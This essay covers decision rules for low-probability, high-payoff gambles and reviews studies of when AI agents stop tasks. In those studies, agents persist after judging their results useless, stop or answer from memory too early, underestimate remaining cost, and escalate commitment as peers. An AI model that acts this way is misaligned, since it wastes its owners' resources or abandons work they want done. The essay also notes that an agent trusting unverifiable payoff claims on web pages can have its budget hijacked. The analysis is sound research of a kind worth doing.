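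It also has to stick to the plan. When 100 attempts remain, their combined chance of success is just under 1 in 10,000, so an agent that reconsiders will quit. If it foresees this with 101 attempts left, it knows it would make only one more, which isn't worth making on its own. The same reasoning applies with 102 left, and so on back to the start. An agent that predicts its own choices correctly and can't commit itself therefore never makes the first attempt.

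Deciding what counts as one plan is just as difficult. In an example Kosonen discusses, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, while one donor's $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. Under Condorcet's cutoff, a single funder with $1 billion should count the effect, but 100,000 donors who give $10,000 each should ignore theirs, even though their combined donations do as much good.

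Beckstead and Thomas also point out that if a payoff can take any value between 0 and 1, each exact value has a probability of zero, so the agent would have to ignore them all. Their repair, called tail discounting, has the agent ignore only the extreme ends of the distribution, except to break ties. The agent sets aside the best outcomes up to a total probability of, say, 1 in 100,000, and does the same for the worst. This rule can handle continuous payoffs, but the cutoff is still abrupt. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the cutoff is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one life. The agent is also still as reckless as before when the probability is above the cutoff, even at 1.1 in 100,000.

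The cutoff can also lead an agent to undo its own decisions. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that ignoring small probabilities violates independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second.

Suppose a project's first stage has a 10% chance of success, and its second stage then has a 1-in-5,000 chance of winning 10 million. The overall chance is 1 in 50,000, which an agent using Buffon's cutoff ignores, so it would pay 1 to replace the second stage with a sure 1,000. If the first stage succeeds, the chance of the large prize rises to 1 in 5,000, which the agent does count, and it will pay another 1 to swap back. It has then paid 2 for the project it started with. If the first stage fails, it has lost 1. Kosonen considers several ways for an agent to avoid this exploitation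 and concludes that the problem still undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences.

Nicholas Smith has argued that because nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, a decision rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that if the agent may ignore anything below some margin, the same tolerance lets it ignore anything below twice that margin, then three times, and eventually everything. This objection seems too quick to rule out a working cutoff, since engineers routinely use fixed tolerances. But it does show that imprecision alone doesn't determine where an agent should put the cutoff.

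### Staking a share of what is left

Players in triple-or-nothing are ruined because they must bet everything. If they could choose their stake, they could use the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. Under this rule, a gambler bets the share of her wealth that makes it grow fastest over many rounds.

If she stakes a share f on each bet, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds about half the bets win, so her average growth per round, in logarithms, is

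½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 1/4. A win and a loss together then multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, which is growth of about 6% per round.

| Share staked | Typical growth per round | Wealth after 50 wins and 50 losses, from $1 | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | $47 | $132 |
| 25% | 6% | $361 | $130,000 |
| 50% | 0% | $1 | $4.9 billion |
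| 100% | ruin | $0 | $4 × 10^17 |

The last two columns move apart because the average depends more and more on a few extremely lucky runs.

For a gamble that pays b times the stake with probability p, the Kelly share of wealth to stake is p − (1 − p)/b. For a 1% chance of 1,500 at a cost of 10, this is about 0.34%, so 10 is the ideal stake for an agent with about 3,000. If the cost is fixed at 10, an attempt raises the expected logarithm of wealth if the agent has at least about 1,300. An agent that started with 3,000 and followed this rule would stop after 170 straight failures, whereas one that maximised expected value would continue until it could no longer afford an attempt.

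The relevant wealth is usually the owner's. An agent with a budget of 3,000 that works for a company with 10 million should treat an attempt costing 10 as trivial. It will stop too early if it treats its budget as the total wealth.

The Kelly share is never larger than p, however large the prize. If Pascal could choose how much to pay, he would give the mugger less than one 10-quadrillionth of his wealth. But if the mugger insists on the whole wallet and Pascal has other wealth, a large enough promise will still persuade him, because logarithms have no upper limit. No promise will persuade him to stake everything he has, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A commenter on *Triple or nothing paradox* notes that a player with logarithmic utility refuses even the first bet in the original game.

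People disagree about why anyone should follow the Kelly rule. Some supporters treat growth as a goal in itself. If they play long enough, a gambler who always stakes a quarter will almost certainly end up ahead of one who always stakes some other fixed share, whatever utility either assigns to money. Critics, most famously the economist Paul Samuelson, reply that "almost certainly" leaves out how much the Kelly gambler gives up in the remaining cases. Someone who values every dollar equally should prefer the enormous averages in the last column, however many rounds she plays. These critics think the Kelly rule is right only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

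The critics are right that the mathematics can't settle what an agent should want. The disagreement over fanaticism is also about whether to aim for a very high chance of coming out ahead or for the highest average payoff. The argument from growth is weaker for a search that the agent will make only once, with no winnings to reinvest. For repeated bets with a shared budget, though, the rule has a practical advantage because the agent is never ruined and can still take good opportunities that arrive later.

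### When larger promises are less believable

All these rules take the agent's estimates as given, but an agent could instead doubt them. In Bostrom's story, before the mugger mentions magic, Pascal gives him about a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this reasoning.

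Whether a larger promise can justify handing over the wallet depends on how fast the probability that it is true falls as the promised amount grows. If a promise that is ten times larger is ten times less likely to be true, every promise has the same expected payoff, in this case 0.1 livres, and none is worth a wallet containing 10. If the probability falls only with the square root of the promised amount, the expected payoff keeps rising, and a promise of a million livres is enough to justify handing over the wallet.

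Yudkowsky originally worried that a common way of setting probabilities makes them fall far too slowly as payoffs grow. In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's probability. But short programs can describe huge numbers. In a notation that repeats exponentiation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger's threat uses an even larger number. Writing one more arrow (^) adds only a few bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the payoff grows by a vastly larger one.

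Another reply is that refusing to pay might be just as likely to save those people as to kill them. Yudkowsky answers that the two probabilities would have to be exactly equal, because with stakes this large, even a tiny difference between them would determine whether to pay.

Robin Hanson proposed a more direct remedy, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. If one person could decide the fate of N others, very few people could be in that position, so an agent should divide the probability that it is in that position by about N. The expected payoff then stops growing with the size of the promised payoff. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead an agent to dismiss a claim that it could affect many people, even when the evidence for the claim was good. A scientist who had found a cure for a common disease would start with a heavy penalty against believing it,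 though ordinary experimental evidence could overcome that penalty.

A software agent that multiplies any stated payoff by a small probability lets whoever writes the largest figure on a web page control its budget. When a claim comes with a request for money and can't be checked, that is evidence against it, and the agent should account for this before multiplying.

### Why the best-looking long shot disappoints

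Estimates can be too high even when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described one cause, which they called the optimiser's curse. An agent that estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because an option is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high.

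Suppose ten options are all worth 10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 25 on average, or about 35 with 100 options. If we add ten ordinary options that are also worth 10, but whose errors have a standard deviation of only 1, the highest estimate will belong to one of the more uncertain options over 99% of the time. Long shots are usually the hardest options to estimate, so the ones at the top of an agent's list tend to be the most overestimated.

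The remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar options have been worth before, and to move uncertain estimates further. If past values and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the variance of past values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two ideas for speeding up a program, each costing 60 to try. Similar ideas have been worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 20.

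| | Ordinary idea | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 70 | 150 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 10 | 60 |
| Weight on the estimate, w | 400/500 = 0.8 | 400/4,000 = 0.1 |
| Corrected estimate | 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 64 | 40 + 0.1 × 110 = 51 |

Before the correction, the long shot looks more than twice as good. Afterwards, only the ordinary idea is worth its cost.

If the error were fixed, the agent would still choose a long shot whose first estimate was large enough. But errors usually grow with the size of the claim. If the agent assumes that the error is always 40% of the first estimate, as it is for this long shot, the corrected value peaks at 52 for an estimate of about 104 and then falls. An estimate of 1,000 is corrected to 42, and an estimate of a million to almost exactly 40. The agent then treats a huge promise as no evidence, which is how most people treat the mugger.

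The same curse affects an agent that re-estimates a prize after every failure. If it thinks of ten new reasons to continue each time and acts on the most persuasive, its estimate will drift upwards without any new evidence, because it is always choosing the maximum. It should apply the correction to these later estimates too, or keep its original estimate unless it learns something specific.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story along these lines, with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Such corrections depend on the prior, and a bell curve gives extreme values very little probability. In the example above, a value of 1,000 would be 48 standard deviations above the mean, so the prior gives it a chance of less than one in 10^500. If one idea in 10,000 really were worth that much, the agent would dismiss its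 high estimate of that idea as an error. A heavy-tailed prior would shrink large estimates less, but the agent would again have to decide how much to give up for a small chance of an enormous gain.

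## Whether current AI agents stop when they should

To follow any of these rules, an agent has to estimate the resources the rest of a task will require and how likely it is to succeed. It also has to judge whether its latest results are useful, and then act on its conclusions. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a model that is good at one is often poor at another.

### Estimating what is left

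*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. The models had to push boxes onto targets in puzzles, answer questions with a search tool, fix reported bugs in real software, and manage a simulated warehouse with limited money, time and storage space.

Each model first worked through its tasks without a budget limit. The researchers then replayed every run to the same model and asked it, turn by turn, how much more of the budget it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Asking afterwards kept the tokens used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

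The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, when the estimated range missed the true remaining cost, it was more often too low than too high. Within an environment, weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. However, the model that succeeded most often didn't always give the best estimates. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% vs. 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% vs. 36.5%).

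The models were also slow to identify failing runs. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

A verdict of "impossible" is therefore strong evidence that a run will fail, but "feasible" is only weak evidence that it will succeed. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and a model's verdict is "impossible" at 3% of the points in successful runs and 30% of those in failing runs, roughly in line with these results. A verdict of "feasible" then raises the chance of success from 50% to 58%, while "impossible" lowers it to 9%.

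### What a success must be worth

Lin and colleagues also calculated that automatically ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. Savings and false alarms were both highest for GPT-5.2 and lowest for Opus 4.7.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Early stopping pays if

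share of runs that fail × share of their tokens saved × cost of a failed run > drop in success rate × value of a success

For example, suppose half of all runs fail, early stopping saves half of their tokens, and the success rate drops by 3 points. Early stopping then saves an average of a quarter of the cost of a failed run, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than 0.25/0.03, or about 8 times that cost. The five models' actual failure rates and savings, combined with the reported range of drops in success rate, put the limit between about 3 and 19 times the cost of a failed run. A developer who pays $1 for a failed run and would gain $50 from a success should therefore ignore the warnings.

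For long shots the limit is much higher, because there are fewer successes to lose. In the example, early stopping lowers the success rate from 50% to 47%, which loses 6% of the successes. If the chance of success were 1% and the warnings stayed as accurate, early stopping would be worthwhile for prizes up to about 825 times the cost of a failed run. The prize in the 1% gamble is 150 times the cost of an attempt, so if each attempt were a long run of this kind, early stopping would raise the gamble's value from 5 to about 9.

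These figures make early stopping look better than it is, because they leave out the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn. The warnings may also be less accurate on tasks that are unlikely to succeed, where successes sometimes come late.

A verdict of "impossible" can't serve as a stopping rule by itself, because it doesn't depend on the size of the payoff. In the example above, the verdict divides the odds of success by ten. If success was already unlikely, that raises the break-even payoff about tenfold, which should end a low-value bug hunt but might not end the search for a very valuable proof.

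### Judging results useless and searching anyway

An agent can reach the right judgement and still fail to act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions that required facts from two of ten paragraphs. Each agent had eight actions, including the one that submits an answer. In some versions, the search tool failed throughout, returning paragraphs about something else. In others, it failed only for the first one, two or three results, or only from the third result on, so neither quitting at once nor searching to the end was always right.

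After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, and kept the reply out of the agent's record. The models called 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents submitted an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and ran out of actions on 282 of them. When the researchers instead forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

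Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agents expected further searching to help by asking them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them.

Counting how often agents stop after a long run of failures can be misleading, because an agent that stops late will also have seen more failures. The researchers therefore compared two groups of histories of equal length. In the first, the agent had judged every result useless, while in the second it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If accumulated failures cause an agent to stop, it should stop more often in the first group, but if only the length of the history matters, it should stop equally often in both.

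Without help, all four open-weight models stopped 2 to 11 points less often after an unbroken run of useless results. An agent with one useful result may be able to answer, so stopping less often without one could be sensible. But in a separate analysis that allowed for this, each additional useless result still made the three smaller models slightly less likely to stop.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table gives the average success rate of the four open-weight models across the six versions of the tool and the range of their equal-step differences.

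| Help given to the agent | Average success | Extra chance of stopping after an unbroken useless run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | −11 to −2 points |
| Stopping rule in the prompt | 36% | −31 to +9 points |
| Enforced stopping rule | 40% | +33 to +37 points |
| Stated budget and a price per search | 42% | −19 to +9 points |
| Stated budget | 42% | −20 to 0 points |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 44% | +19 to +27 points |

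With a stated budget, the agent was told how many actions remained and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The three smaller models mostly answered on their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer, which roughly doubled their searches without improving their success rate. Waiting until the last action is reasonable if extra searches carry no penalty, which is why a stated budget does well in the success column.

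That excuse no longer applied when each search deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. Two more searches were then worth making only if they raised the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded by answering almost every question, whatever the evidence, and its success rate was about 5 percentage points higher than under the enforced rule. Stating a penalty for each search can therefore improve an agent's results without making the agent respond to evidence.

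Instructing models in the prompt to stop searching after five consecutive useless results worked only partly. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction some of the time, and the other two models tested answered early regardless of how they judged the results. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on the count either.

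Under the enforced rule, the surrounding program removed the search tool after the fifth useless judgement in a row, so the agent could only answer. Because this guarantees a positive figure in the last column, the change in success is more informative. When the tool failed throughout, every model succeeded more often with the rule than without it. Part of the benefit came from the timing of the stop, and the rest from making the agents answer at all. For the three smaller models, the enforced rule raised overall success by 2.6 to 6.4 points, but it was only 1.1 to 2.9 points better than a version that called results useless at random steps.

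The rule's threshold also works for only some failures. When the tool recovered after exactly five useless results, the enforced rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14, because it ended the search just before the tool started working. An agent can't choose the right threshold without some idea of how often and how soon failing tools recover.

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. But the enforced rule eventually stepped in on 65 questions with a permanently failing tool, and on 29 of these the model used up all its actions when run without the rule. The rule raised the model's success rate with such a tool from 40% to 51%. Across all versions, the average gain was only 2 points, which could be chance in a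 test of 100 questions.

### Dead ends in the record

Language models tested on written scenarios mostly show no tendency to honour sunk costs, although an agent that keeps using a broken tool looks as if it is doing so. Bose's own test found no sunk-cost effect, and an earlier study that Bose cites found a weak to negligible one across eight models.

Barkett and colleagues also had o4-mini advise an executive who had already chosen where to invest. In 500 trials after bad results, it never endorsed a plan to put more money into the same division. This is weak evidence that the model resists escalation, because it endorsed moving the money elsewhere only 13% of the time after bad results, compared with 86% after good ones. A sensible adviser would endorse moving the money more often after bad results than after good ones.

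Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a search task instead of a scenario and included newer models. They invented small collections of documents and asked the agent questions that required four linked facts. Before the agent started, they added ten fabricated searches to its record, all following a trail that could not lead to the answer. For comparison, other records contained ten searches of similar length through neutral documents. The agent could then make 12 tool calls, and the researchers checked whether its searches ever reached the trail that could lead to the answer.

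Eight of nine models always switched when given the neutral record, but eight of the nine switched less often when given the dead-end record. The rate fell by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which switched in only 23.5% of cases with the dead-end record. Claude Fable 5 was not tested because its safety filter blocks fabricated records.

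This is probably not the usual sunk cost fallacy. People commit more to a failing choice when they made it themselves, but Xiao and Yu found no detectable difference when the earlier work was described as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own. The dead-end record also contains names and document titles that suggest further searches along the same trail, which could keep an agent there without any attachment to past effort. Passing the same notes to a fresh agent probably wouldn't help much, but notes that clearly mark the trail as exhausted might.

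### Giving up too soon

Other experiments find the opposite error. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once, in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with one shared budget. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what each model used without a limit. The researchers also ran every problem alone at several budget levels, then calculated which division of the shared budget would have solved the most problems.

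The agents missed some problems that this division would have solved. Under the tight budget, the main cause for four of the six models was spending too much on other problems, which accounted for 59% of these misses for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for Tencent's Hy-3. Under the looser budget, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 55% of misses for GPT-5.5 and 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models had solved these problems when they worked on each one separately.

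Some of these misses are probably bad luck. The researchers chose the best division with hindsight, from only five runs of each problem at each budget level, so the optimiser's curse makes it look better than any agent could expect to do. But hindsight doesn't explain why, when models worked without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the problems came in random order. The models seem to have spent tokens on problems in the order they arrived rather than according to what more work would gain.

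Reasoning at length can also cause early stopping. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, when the tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on. When the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

Agents can stop too late or too early on the same test. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a task in which agents turn their own abilities into reusable tools that use few resources. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent exhausted its budget before choosing to stop, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its work complete early.

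Agents may respond more to cues in their surroundings than to the value of continuing. If the prompt describes a search tool and mentions no limit, they search. If it shows a countdown, many wait for it to end. If they have other problems to work on, they may move on after partial progress. That would explain why the same model can seem to persist too long in one experiment and quit too early in another.

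On hard problems, stopping early can reduce the number of solutions and raise the cost of each one, even when most attempts fail. GPT-6 Astra's ten successful attempts at Erdős problems 74 and 126 cost between $47 and $271, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, and four of them cost more than $200. If the limit in the benchmark run had been $200 instead of $300, and the other 66 conjectures had failed either way, spending would have fallen by a third, but the expected number of solutions would have fallen by 42%. Each solution would have cost about $11,600 instead of $10,100. This estimate is rough because the ten attempts had different budgets and set-ups.

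A stuck agent sometimes needs a new approach more than extra time. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes an attempt to solve ten research problems with AI agents. On one problem, the agents spent eight hours trying to repair the same line of argument, then found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes of a prompt that made them reconsider what kind of problem it was. This is a single case, and nobody knows how long they would have taken without the prompt, but it suggests that an agent should consider changing its approach before it abandons a task.

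*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) explains why that choice is hard. A failure may mean that the approach is wrong or only that the problem is difficult. An agent might start by giving an approach a 50% chance of being sound. Three failures lower that chance to 42% if sound approaches succeed on a tenth of attempts, as in the earlier example, but to 11% if they succeed on half. If the agent doesn't know how difficult the problem is, it can't tell which figure applies. If other approaches also fail, suggesting that the problem is hard, the agent may be right to return to one it had dropped.

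### In the model or in the program

Developers can leave the decision to stop to the model, or build it into the program that runs the model. The failing-tool experiment is the best evidence for using the program. When the program enforced the rule, stopping depended on the evidence in every model tested, and for most models, doubling the budget didn't change when they stopped. Enforcing a rule can also take little computation. For three of the four open-weight models, a program that looked for key words in the agent's reasoning did about as well as one that asked for a separate judgement after every result. A limit that the model can't change also lets the agent commit to a stopping rule, which some of the earlier problems required.

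A fixed program is limited because it has little information about the task. Wang and colleagues tested one that made agents try all six problems before continuing with any of them. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.6 problems to 4.1, but lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.2 to 0.5. They suggest that a brief attempt at a programming problem is informative because the agent can run tests, whereas a brief attempt at an abstract puzzle reveals little about whether more work would help. The model is in a better position than a fixed program to detect such differences.

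Outside advice may not help an agent stop when it should. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested controllers that watch an agent and decide whether it is making progress, lacks information, is repeating a failing approach or is very unlikely to finish within its budget. The controllers raised costs without improving success. The smaller models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also failed to act on a running count of their own judgements, so a warning that an agent can ignore may achieve little. A second copy of the same model isn't a safe check either, because two copies of o4-mini readily escalated their commitment when they decided as peers.

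Training might make the model's own decisions more reliable. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training, the ranges it predicted for the remaining cost missed the true figure more than half the time. Models trained on one task also kept only 17–36% of their score on another.

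For now, the most promising arrangement seems to be for the model to supply estimates and the program to decide whether to continue. The program can record how often each kind of estimate proved right on similar tasks, correct new estimates for the model's optimism, and weigh them against the remaining cost and the value the owner has set for success. It can then stop work on a minor bug the first time the model credibly reports that the task is impossible, but let a search for an important proof continue despite such a report. Even h1, which instructs the model never to give up, could work this way if it collected the model's doubts separately.
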